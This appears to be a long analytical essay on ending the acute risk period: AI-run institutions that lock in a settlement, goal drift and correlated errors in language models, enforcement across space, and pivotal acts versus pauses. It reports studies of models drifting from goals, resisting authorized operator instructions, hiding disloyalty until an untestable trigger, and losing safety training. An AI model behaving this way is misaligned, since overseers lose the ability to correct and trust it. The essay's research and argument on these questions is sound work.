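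The order in which technologies are discovered could greatly affect humanity's chance of survival. Suppose there are ten dangerous technologies, each with one antidote, and that discovering any danger before its antidote is fatal. If the order is random, each antidote has a 50% chance of coming first, so humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. If researchers could raise each antidote's chance to 90%, humanity's chance would rise to 35%. At 99%, it would be 90%.

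*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues for drawing more balls at once, since people might then get a danger and its antidote together. The reasoning is correct, but the effect is small. If people drew these twenty balls two at a time, the chance of getting each antidote before or together with its danger would rise from 50% to 53%.

The essay's argument for speed is better. If an antidote arrives twenty years after the danger, and the danger carries a 1% risk each year, doubling the speed of progress cuts the total risk from 18% to about 10%. If distributing the antidote takes another ten years at either speed, the risk falls only from 26% to 18%.

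The essay also argues that governments probably can't steer technology well. On its account, nobody working on quantum mechanics could have foreseen nuclear weapons, and a ban on laser enrichment would mostly stop law-abiding companies that wanted fuel for power stations, while North Korea would ignore it. The commenter replied that some cases are clear enough to act on, and that not knowing which technologies are dangerous is a reason not to hurry.

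The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks people could learn to tell whether new dangers will stop appearing. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he criticises Bostrom for treating invention as almost random and proposes mapping the tree of possible technologies in advance. He compares this to a car mechanic, who needs to know how the parts depend on one another but not every part in detail. He answers those who call the task impossible by saying that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. That is true, but it doesn't show that this mapping can be done.

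A good map might also be dangerous, by showing a would-be attacker where to look. Nielsen compares some technologies to demons that people summon by saying their names, and thinks early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several people to found what are now leading AI companies. Mapmakers would face the same problem as Szilard, who had to warn colleagues without spreading the secret.

Steering also costs money, and each company would like others to pay for protection. Nielsen suggests taxing the harm AI does to others, similar to a carbon tax, but he recognises that immediate and future harms are hard to treat together. A tax on damage already done would hardly affect a company whose product might cause a catastrophe later.

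### When the cure is dangerous

Critics attack Bostrom's own remedy more than any other part of his argument, and it would have to be extremely reliable. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the world has about 8,000 of them. Suppose each could make a germ that would kill billions. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police would need a 99.9987% chance of catching each one. If the system wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse 800,000 people, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept that ratio after losing a few great cities.

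*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay whose author admits being unsure, points out that a single system of protection is also a single point of failure. People who trusted it might neglect other defences, and anyone who wanted to do great harm would have a reason to seek a job inside it. Officials who could watch everybody might start by preventing massacres and go on to prevent protests, and a regime with such powers might never lose them. Ćirković adds that repression could create more would-be destroyers. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, but even a small effect would matter if one attacker could cause a catastrophe.

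If total surveillance removed a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe but had a 0.1% yearly chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would be no improvement for people who considered the two outcomes equally bad.

Bostrom accepts much of this. He warns against "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a government builds the system but promises not to use it fully, and says he hasn't judged whether surveillance would be worthwhile overall. Commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed out that his critics sometimes miss these caveats, though his summary does say that general protection from weapons anyone could make would require ubiquitous worldwide surveillance. Nielsen would rather ask whether people could design surveillance with very strong guarantees for liberty. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems have had little outside oversight, because that leaves obvious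 improvements to try.

Narrower controls would carry less of this danger. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine, and that laboratories could screen staff who handle dangerous germs. Governments could adopt these measures without watching everybody, but the measures would only protect against dangers that governments had already thought of.

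## Whether AI-run institutions could keep a settlement stable

Protecting against weapons that anyone could make would require guards who stayed honest and alert for as long as people could make the weapons. Human organisations rarely manage that for even a century. The strongest argument that a settlement could last anyway is that AI systems might be able to run it instead of people.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes that argument in full. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues only that it would be possible for a dominant institution with such AI to pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The goal could be as narrow as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, which is close to what a settlement on AI would need.

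### How the institution would work

The founders would first have to record what they wanted. Writing preserves very little of an author's thinking, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, about a technology they never saw. The founders could instead spend years discussing difficult cases with an AI system and then store it. When a hard case came up later, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the facts and ask for a ruling.

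A stored AI system is a file, and files decay slowly as disks fail and single bits flip. The simplest form of digital error correction is to keep three copies and trust the majority on each bit. If each copy has a chance p of being wrong, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or when all three are, which has probability p³. Together these come to

3p² − 2p³.

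If p is 1%, the majority is wrong only about once in 3,400 times.

Extra copies make errors much rarer. Suppose the institution stores a record of ten trillion bits, a little over a terabyte, and compares and repairs the copies once a year. If each copy of each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, about 30 million bits would be wrong after a million years with three copies. With nine copies, the chance that even one bit was wrong would be about one in 800 million. Error-correcting codes achieve this with less storage, and computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each part several times on different machines. The method assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would keep copies all over the world.

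AI systems would also do the institution's work. They would have to learn to do it, and learning might change their aims. Forethought proposes resetting them often to a tested state and having copies with less exposure to new information supervise those with more. For example, an AI engineer might spend months on a design while copies that had spent far less time on it approved each step. Other copies could vote on important decisions, and inspectors could examine a system's internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

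Finally, the institution would have to withstand threats to its power. States have fallen to invaders, succession disputes, rebellious armies and technologies that favoured new ways of living. A world government would have no foreign enemies, software doesn't age, and loyal AI soldiers wouldn't join a coup. The institution could also assign one AI to watch each person. At the 2022 rental prices Forethought cites, that would have cost about $88,000 per person each year, or roughly six times the world's output in total. The price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade, and at that rate the cost after two decades might be a sixth of today's output. Forethought thinks much less monitoring would be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it did not govern. The next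 section covers that last problem.

### How long, and how likely

Forethought is most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to give up growth and new ideas could avoid nearly every source of change. Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Forethought cites Ord's estimate of their risk, about one in 10,000 per century, which would leave only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But machines would be at less risk, because large asteroids and eruptions do most of their damage by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

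Leaving aliens aside, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. It also thinks the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. The exceptions it lists are the eventual exhaustion of usable energy, a physical event that disrupts the whole universe, and an encounter with an alien civilisation, which is probably billions of years away.

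The paper identifies keeping the AI systems' aims intact as the weakest step in its argument. It considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but states that it has no argument ruling out every source of drift. It also assumes that somebody has solved the alignment problem and that most of the world's powers have agreed to set up the institution. The institution could therefore end the acute risk period only after humanity had come through the most dangerous part of it.

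Aligning the institution's AI would be easier than usual, since human-level AI would be enough and the institution could ban faster but less reliable competitors. But relying on human-level AI is also a weakness in a settlement meant to prevent superintelligence. If a hidden project built something much more capable, the AIs running the institution might not understand what it was doing. Forethought accepts that the institution might have to prohibit any AI better than its own. Forethought's main uncertainty about outside attack is cybersecurity, because a flaw in a highly centralised system could do damage worldwide.

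### A perfect copy of the wrong rule

Error correction preserves whatever the founders stored, including their mistakes. If the AI's aims were slightly wrong on the first day, nine copies would preserve the error for a million years. Forethought replies that small differences may not matter. For example, a system meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction needn't judge every borderline case as its founders would, as long as it stops all the flagrant ones.

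That is a good answer for nuclear weapons, which have changed little in principle since the 1950s, but it is less convincing for AI. A guardian that enforced MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP to the letter would be nearly useless within a few years as training methods improved. To remain useful, it would have to enforce the purpose of the rule and decide for itself what counted as dangerous.

To limit arbitrary rulings, Forethought suggests giving several copies of the AI the same facts in different orders and comparing their conclusions. If the copies could not agree, the institution could choose an option that was mediocre but definitely not catastrophic, and avoid similar cases in future. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technology. A safe option may not always exist. For example, if the copies disagreed over whether a brain implant had made its users superintelligent, either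 banning or allowing it could be a grave mistake.

Stable wording is also weak evidence of stable behaviour. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions. The models kept professing honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in a run of more than 100 versions. But the experiment measured only what the instructions contained, not whether the models' behaviour changed.

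### Whether AI systems keep their aims

AI systems have become better at holding a goal during a single task. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave models a simulated investment fund to run and a goal to pursue, then exposed them to messages urging a different goal. All the models drifted to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which had to maximise profit despite pressure to invest in greener companies. Only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations over 30 rounds.

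The same models did much worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had steered away from its goal. Several continued the drift, and some seemed to recognise the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift across the tests. AI systems in an institution would constantly face this situation if they inherited one another's unfinished work, so one weak system could cause stronger ones to drift.

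Conversation can also move a model away from its trained character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of three open models to measure how far they strayed from their usual assistant role. The models strayed most when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the models to reflect on their own nature. Keeping the measure within its normal range reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable. This supports Forethought's hope that supervisors could detect and correct drift using a model's internal activity.

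Resetting an AI system is harder when it keeps memories. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored notes about a user's impatience or thrift in the memory of eight models. In unrelated tasks, these notes raised the rate of degraded choices to between 38% and 83%, compared with 5 to 12% when the notes were neutral. In a small pilot, *Layered Mutability* (2026) found that restoring an agent's original description of itself did not restore its behaviour while its memories remained, although the pilot couldn't establish that the memories were the cause. Wiping the memory as well restores the system's exact starting state, but erases everything it has learned about its work.

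Further training poses a bigger problem, because it changes the weights themselves. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that after safety-trained models were trained on 60,000 harmless chemistry lessons, attempts to extract harmful answers succeeded between 20 and 60% of the time, up from about 2%. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) likewise found that small amounts of conflicting later data could override motives that one method had instilled partway through training.

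These effects are often reversible. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry lessons brought the success rate back to about 2%. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that training a model in generally beneficial traits made its good behaviour harder to dislodge with harmful prompts or training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), two rounds of corrupting training made about 25% of a model's responses broadly misaligned. When researchers suppressed certain internal features throughout the training, the figure was only 0.024%. Suppressing them only after the model had become misaligned worked less well. An institution that controlled all of its systems' training could use such methods routinely, whereas the experiments that produced these effects mostly show what happens without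 precautions.

Some values are hard to remove from AI models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to express the opinions of particular social groups. Further training on perfectly balanced examples, using one common method, barely changed those opinions. Smaller models that learned from the first ones also picked up the opinions, even though their training data contained no questions about opinions. A hidden bias in an AI guardian could reach its successors in the same way.

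AIs guarding a long-lasting settlement would probably be replaced by successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a rule under which an AI helps to build the next generation only if that generation will carry the same guarantees, and warns that this would be even harder than steering one system reliably. An institution that replaced its AI every ten years would make 100,000 such handovers in a million years. For the institution to have a 90% chance of keeping its aims through all of them, each handover could have only about a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Confirming a rate that low would take about three million trial handovers without a failure. Software could run that many, but the trials would have to resemble handovers to systems that didn't exist yet.

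### Voters who make the same mistake

Majority voting can correct flipped bits across copies of data because faults on different disks are independent. Fifteen independent judges who were each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 99.6% of the time. AI models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they were made by different companies.

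*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority verdict of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N voters are worth only

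N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.2, a thousand voters are worth about five, and a million are worth no more. Copies of one AI system would presumably be more alike than products of rival companies. Training them to be consistent isn't a safe remedy for disagreement either. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven such methods to 108 deliberately flawed models. The training generally reduced cheating on tasks, but made the models more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

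Forethought recommends using votes among copies only to correct drift that is effectively random, and relies on tests and internal inspection to find shared flaws. It acknowledges that tests could miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees something testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody knows how to break down. The institution could supervise systems more closely whenever anything unprecedented appeared, but this works only if the supervisors don't share the flaw. The argument therefore depends far more on reliable inspection of a system's internal workings than on the number of copies.

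### Keeping a way to change course

A settlement that cannot erode also preserves its mistakes. The American constitution of 1787, for example, protected the import of enslaved people and barred any amendment of that protection before 1808. Congress banned the imports from the first day it could. Had the protection been permanent and its guardians incorruptible, no change in public opinion would have mattered. People today are probably wrong about something equally serious, perhaps the rights of digital minds, as Yudkowsky feared, and AI-run institutions could make that mistake permanent. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models societies whose members often use AI, and identifies a risk that AI aligned to fixed values will lock those values in.

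The obvious remedy is to let people amend the rules. Forethought thinks it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all influences except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Making some rules permanent may also protect people's freedom to change the others, by preventing anyone from locking in worse values later. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish its basic democratic principles.

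But an amendment can also remove the protection against catastrophe. Suppose the founding rules have a 30% chance of containing a disastrous mistake. If nobody can amend them, the settlement has a 70% chance of turning out well. If people can amend them, assume that they correct any such mistake in time, but that each year there is a 0.1% chance that a demagogue or a frightened public uses the same power to wreck the settlement. The amendable settlement's chance of surviving stays above 70% for about 350 years, then falls below it. If the yearly danger halved at the end of each century, however, that chance would never fall below about 82%.

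That is an argument for making the rules gradually harder to amend. Forethought describes an institution designed to last only a few decades at first and to become more stable as people grow surer of what they want. The danger is that the people who decide when there has been enough reflection may be the ones who like the present rules.

An AI guardian would also have to distinguish lawful amendments to its instructions from attempts to corrupt them. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in their agents' standing instructions partway through a task. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A guardian that behaved like Qwen would ignore a lawful amendment, and one that behaved like the GPT models might obey anyone who gained access to its instructions. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found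 that models kept to some decisions learned in safety training even when an authorized operator instructed otherwise, and that further training sometimes made them more resistant. Menon and colleagues warn that agents more resistant to drift may also be harder to correct.

Requiring several votes, years apart, would make amendments safer. The same panic can mislead many voters at once, much as copies of a model can share an error, but panics usually pass. If a bad amendment had a 10% chance of passing any one vote, it would pass three votes held twenty years apart one time in a thousand, provided that whatever misled voters the first time was gone by the second. But a good amendment would also have to wait forty years, and in that time a guardian whose aims had begun to shift could become much harder to correct.

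## Whether restraint can be enforced across space

An AI-run institution that governed the whole Earth could still lose control of people who left the planet. As an example of lock-in, Forethought suggests that worldwide coordination may become permanently impossible if independent groups send settlers in different directions. Supporters of settlement value the same dispersal because people on other worlds would survive a disaster on one. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Forethought quotes, valued outer space as a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics", which would also mean escape from its treaties.

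### What distance protects against

The case for dispersal is strong for disasters confined to one planet. JordanStone (2025) points out in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that a settlement elsewhere could carry on after a nuclear war, a huge eruption or an asteroid impact on Earth. But it would have to live without supplies from Earth, which no settlement can do yet. Almost none of these disasters would leave Earth less habitable than Mars.

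A hostile AI could follow the settlers, for instance by sending self-replicating probes, spacecraft that mine material where they land and build copies of themselves. Suppose settlers leave at half the speed of light, ten years ahead of such a probe. They are five light years away when the probe sets out, and if it travels at nine tenths of the speed of light, it catches them twelve and a half years later. Nobody has built either craft, but no known law of physics forbids them.

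Each settlement could also build a hostile AI of its own. Toby Ord, commenting on JordanStone's post, offered a simple model in which every planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the planets. Survivors resettle the dead planets unless all of them die in the same century. The risk of losing every planet in a given century is 10% with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with about six, at roughly seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63%.

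Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, and the model assumes that a single planet can destroy all the others. Vacuum decay would make that possible. Some physicists suspect that empty space is not in its most stable state. If so, a disturbance might start a bubble of destruction that grows at nearly the speed of light. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay, puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger this deliberately at around 25%, but that is one writer's judgement about unsettled physics. Settlements might also behave alike. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), JordanStone argues that the danger largely goes away if advanced societies come to agree that they shouldn't risk everything.

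Whether a hostile AI could destroy distant settlements by more ordinary means depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage in space. JordanStone at first thought that attack would eventually win. Lukas Finnveden replied that a weapon fired from light years away has to concentrate its energy on a tiny target, which can dodge unpredictably before the attack arrives. By 2026 JordanStone also leaned towards defence. If they are right, settlers could hold off a hostile AI sent from Earth, but also any police force sent to make them keep a treaty.

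Dispersal will probably also come too late to end the acute risk period. JordanStone reports that forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 2248 for the first crewed mission to another star. That is more than two centuries after an unrestricted race would produce superintelligence in the *AI 2040* scenario.

Complete isolation is possible in principle, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually separate distant groups of galaxies for ever. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* estimates that this will happen to our own group in 100 to 150 billion years. The commenter also suggested that probes flying apart at nearly light speed might put some settlements beyond the reach of any shared catastrophe, but speed alone can't do this, because light from one probe would eventually catch the other.

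### How far a police force can reach

Suppose a settlement at distance d starts to build a forbidden AI. The news travels at the speed of light, c, and reaches Earth after a time d/c. A response travelling at speed v then needs a further d/v. If T is the settlement's breakout time, the response arrives soon enough only if

d/c + d/v < T, or d < T / (1/c + 1/v).

If breakout takes one year, a response sent as a light-speed signal can arrive in time up to half a light year away, because news of the breakout must first travel back at light speed. For a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed, the limit is about 0.09 light years. Neptune, the outermost planet, is about four light hours away, so all the planets are well within both limits. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, far outside them.

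The table gives the total delay, from the violation to the arrival of the response.

| Place | Light takes, one way | Response by signal | Ship at a tenth of light speed | Today's spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 14 seconds | About 3 days |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | Half an hour to 4 hours | 7 months to nearly 3 years |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 47 years | About 75,000 years |

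The speed of light sets the delays in the first two columns. Nobody knows a way to send a message faster than light, and quantum entanglement, which some people have suggested using, cannot do it. The ship at a tenth of light speed is speculative. The fastest spacecraft so far, the Parker Solar Probe, reached about 0.06% of light speed, and only while falling past the Sun.

With today's rockets, the limit already matters at Mars. The flight takes about seven months, and good launch dates come only every 26 months, so a settlement there that needed a year to break out could do so before anyone from Earth arrived. Shorter breakout times would bring the limit closer. In Forethought's calculation for Plan A, an intelligence explosion in 2040 could take less than a day. With one day of warning, a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach Saturn but not Uranus.

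The formula also understates the difficulty of enforcement, because it assumes that observers recognise the violation at once, that leaders decide at once, and that a ship is waiting with enough force to win when it arrives. Any time these steps take must be subtracted from T. Responding by signal avoids the journey, but it works only if a guard is already in place at the settlement, such as a device that obeys the signal. Plan A's chips, which stop when the "continue" messages stop, are one example. Using them at another star would not shorten the delay, because news of the violation would still have to reach Earth, and the last "continue" message sent before then would still be on its way to the settlement.

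### Punishment that arrives late

Governments often deter crimes that they cannot prevent, so a late response might still be useful. Empires have held together despite delays of up to about three months, such as the nineteenth-century voyage from England to Australia, according to a note in Forethought's article that credits Kevin Kohler. Nobody knows how quickly control weakens with longer delays.

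The model of self-enforcing agreements gives a rough answer for settlements that could punish each other only by ending their cooperation. In the earlier example, with next year's payoff worth 0.9 of this year's, an agreement survived only if a cheat lost its advantage within about six and a half years. If two settlements are a distance d apart, a cheat keeps its advantage for 2d/c, the time light takes to carry the news out and the other side's reaction back. They could therefore keep such an agreement only within about 3.3 light years of each other, less than the distance to Proxima Centauri. If they valued next year at 0.99 of this year, as very long-lived people or AI systems might, the limit would be about 34 light years.

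The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so punishment could take too long to arrive to deter even very patient actors. Late punishment also would not deter anyone who expected to win permanently or did not care about surviving. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) adds that distant settlements would have little reason to spend resources punishing an aggressor, and would probably prefer to strengthen their own defences.

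### Controlling who leaves

Since the authorities cannot catch settlers later, they could control departures. All early departures must start in the solar system, which lies inside the limit.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that large-scale space settlement would make humanity less safe, partly because people might use asteroid deflection as a weapon and partly because separate worlds would grow into rivals with little in common. He also pointed out that the long-range nuclear missile, which travels through space, is already one of the main products of the space age. He based his prediction of rivalry on the history of states on Earth, which may be a poor guide to worlds that are very hard to invade.

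A less drastic rule would require permission to leave. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space and makes them responsible for authorising and continually supervising what their companies do there. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, thinks existing law probably covers missions to other stars. A government could use that law to refuse a launch, but it could not continually supervise a ship that takes eight and a half years to answer a question. It would therefore have to settle everything important before launch, including which computers the settlers could take.

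Launches of large ships would be hard to hide, because each tonne moving at a tenth of light speed carries about as much energy as the world now uses in electricity in a day and a half. But *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) notes that proposals for self-replicating probes go down to 30 grams and below. At the same speed, a 30-gram probe would need only about as much energy as a large power station produces in four hours, before counting losses and the fuel to slow down. Whether 30 grams could hold a machine that rebuilds an industry is pure speculation. If it could, inspectors would have to watch a great many places and never miss a launch.

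Slow ships are much less of a worry. A ship travelling at 1% of light speed would take about 425 years to reach Proxima Centauri. Guards travelling at 10% of light speed could leave 380 years later and arrive first.

Sandberg also gives a reason to think that some governments would accept a delay. On a journey of a billion light years, a ship that is faster by a billionth of light speed arrives a year earlier, so waiting a year for engines that much faster loses no time. If rivals can see each other's plans, the group with the most resources wins no matter when the race starts. That gives the weaker group a motive to launch early and in secret, much as a weaker country has the most to gain from a hidden AI project.

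Monitoring only interstellar launches would miss an important part of this race. In one of Sandberg's examples, a richer group sets out directly for a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. A poorer group first gathers material from nearby space, uses it to build faster ships, and arrives in 214 years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space governance to keep options open, and warns that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing unowned resources within the solar system. To keep options open, a delay would have to cover mining as well as launches.

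### Guards that travel with the settlers

The remaining option is to send an enforcer with each colony, an idea Forethought took from the space supplement to *AI 2040*. In it, the AI Futures Project suggests that every probe sent to settle another star should carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that stops the colony from seizing what belongs to others. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people's rights.

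In Forethought's version, the guard keeps enough power to defeat anyone in its star system. It checks large factories, audits how people use their computers, and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it. No probe may leave without a copy of the guard, because settlers who arrived without one might outrun or overpower any guard that came later. In all other matters, the settlers govern themselves.

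*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes starting on Earth, with a guard of this kind at the centre of a treaty between the United States and China to avoid an all-out race to superintelligence. This proposal is the closest link between space governance and restraint on AI. A guard that enforced the treaty on Earth could also go with the settlers, but governments would first have to build one they trusted.

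Copying the guard's values without error is relatively easy, as explained earlier, but it would be much harder to show that billions of guards would all keep behaving properly in places their makers had never seen. If the galaxy had 100 billion settled star systems with one guard each, a 90% chance that no guard ever failed would require a lifetime failure rate of about one in a trillion per guard. Testers would need about three trillion trials without a failure to confirm that rate.

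Forethought also identifies a conflict between safety and variety. Identical guards might all share a flaw, but using more designs raises the chance that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1% chance that every guard fails. Using ten independent designs means about a 10% chance that at least one fails, but each failure affects only a tenth of the settlements. Ten designs are better if the main fear is that the guards themselves become tyrants, while a single design is better if one unguarded settlement could destroy everybody.

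Guards also need new instructions when people discover new dangers or change their minds. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send updates, but these travel at light speed too, so settlements across the galaxy would follow rules up to 100,000 years out of date. An attacker who could forge an update could also take control of every guard. *Probability of s-risk* proposes making the guards' values almost impossible to alter, which would prevent this attack but also preserve any mistake in those values. Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies. It says it would probably oppose using guards at all if nobody could guarantee that they would enforce only a narrow code.

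Some objections to the scenario's space rules concern what the guards would enforce. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that the epilogue turns the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent property rights over galaxies. Perfectly reliable guards would strengthen this objection, since no later generation could redistribute anything. Another reader asked why AI systems wise enough to define torture and slavery for the guards' code could not soon settle other moral questions. In one reply, the AI Futures Project said that it wanted to describe concrete solutions, but that in practice people should mostly be handing decisions to AI systems by then. It also conceded that making AI systems good enough at philosophy may be very difficult.

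A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed a more cautious route than dividing up the universe at once. People would expand their resources tenfold at a time, look at what went wrong, and leave the solar system only after about seven such steps. The light-speed limit is a good argument for this. Guards on Mars or around Saturn would face settlers with real reasons to cheat, and Earth could still see a failure and respond within hours or days if it had much faster ships than today's. From Proxima Centauri, the first report of a failure would take more than four years to reach Earth.

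## How belief in a single exit or in permanent vigilance changes strategy

Governments and AI companies have to act without knowing whether the acute risk period can end. If it can, a short effort to end it may be worthwhile even if it is very expensive or quite dangerous, because it has to succeed only once. If it can't, they should avoid anything that people couldn't keep up for centuries.

### One decisive act

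Yudkowsky's strategy depends most heavily on an exit. He hoped the first developer with a safe enough AI would use it for a "pivotal act", a single act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) is an AI that destroys every GPU, the type of chip most AI runs on. He gave this as a rough measure of the power needed, not as the act he would choose. He also argued that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform a pivotal act, so the developer would have to align a dangerous system.

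Destroying the chips would end the danger only if nobody could make more, so the developer would have to keep destroying new ones or police chip factories from then on.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected that the harm begins long before anyone has such an AI. A company that plans to disable its rivals' computers by force threatens those rivals and their governments, which gives them reason to hurry, hide their work and refuse to cooperate. This makes the race more dangerous for everyone, including the company. Critch would rather developers use AI to demonstrate the danger and leave enforcement to public institutions.

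*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a related argument about governments. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both assumptions are true, a state losing the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. The paper adds that racing makes loss of control more likely and could undermine liberal democracy in the winning country. Yudkowsky's best reply is that somebody will build the dangerous system whether or not anyone plans a pivotal act. But that is a reason to stop everyone, which MIRI now proposes to do by treaty.

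### A pause with a planned end

The AI Futures Project also wants an exit, but would approach it over a decade, with many countries taking part. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Under Plan A, the United States and China would briefly stop training new models, then raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step. They would pause again in about 2035, when AI would outperform top human experts, and keep it at that level for roughly five years while the AI worked on alignment.

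The plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* doesn't assume that these systems would have good aims. They would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor them. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability, so that no project gained the overwhelming lead that a pivotal act requires.

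In the scenario described in *Introducing Plan A*, the exit comes in about 2040, when people who are very sure that the AIs are aligned give them final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons. Alexander calls this the "sovereignty layer" of government. Elected or unelected human leaders would still run day-to-day policy, but an AI would refuse a leader who tried to launch missiles in a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says this timing is mainly for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should let them take it.

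Kokotajlo doesn't claim that Plan A would be safe. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted it, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he thought every alternative was worse. He and his co-authors gave governments only a 5 to 20% chance of adopting Plan A or something like it. Under the plan, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment was still unsolved in 2040.

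### Halts with no fixed end

Plan S (for "shutdown") is the project's name for a full halt to the development of more capable AI. In the version its authors prefer, governments would stop development for several years, work out a safe way forward and then resume slowly. Some supporters want to gain more than 25 years.

MIRI's treaty would last potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, though they leave the details open:

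- Alignment researchers have a record, built up over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems.
- A single project, monitored by the whole world, does the building with due caution.

Governments might also want answers on unemployment and the concentration of power. Even MIRI therefore expects the halt to end, provided people can meet the conditions. The main practical difference from Plan A is that nobody would build expert-level AIs during MIRI's halt, whereas Plan A would have the world spend the pause working with millions of them. MIRI's treaty rules them out because AI that could automate AI research would let people make up for a shortage of chips. If such AI existed, governments would have to control how people run models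 as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive.

People who recommend adaptation, such as Toner, don't need to assume that the acute period will end. But their strategy suits dangers that society can survive, so someone would still have to prevent an irreversible loss of control.

### Why not simply wait

The case for setting a date starts from the belief that no long pause will hold. In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of Plan A's authors estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040, and about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach expert-level AI undetected by then. Both risks grow with time, and training keeps getting cheaper. Alexander adds that AI could protect people from nuclear war, engineered disease and other dangers, so delay leaves them exposed for longer. He thinks these reasons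 allow decades of delay but not centuries.

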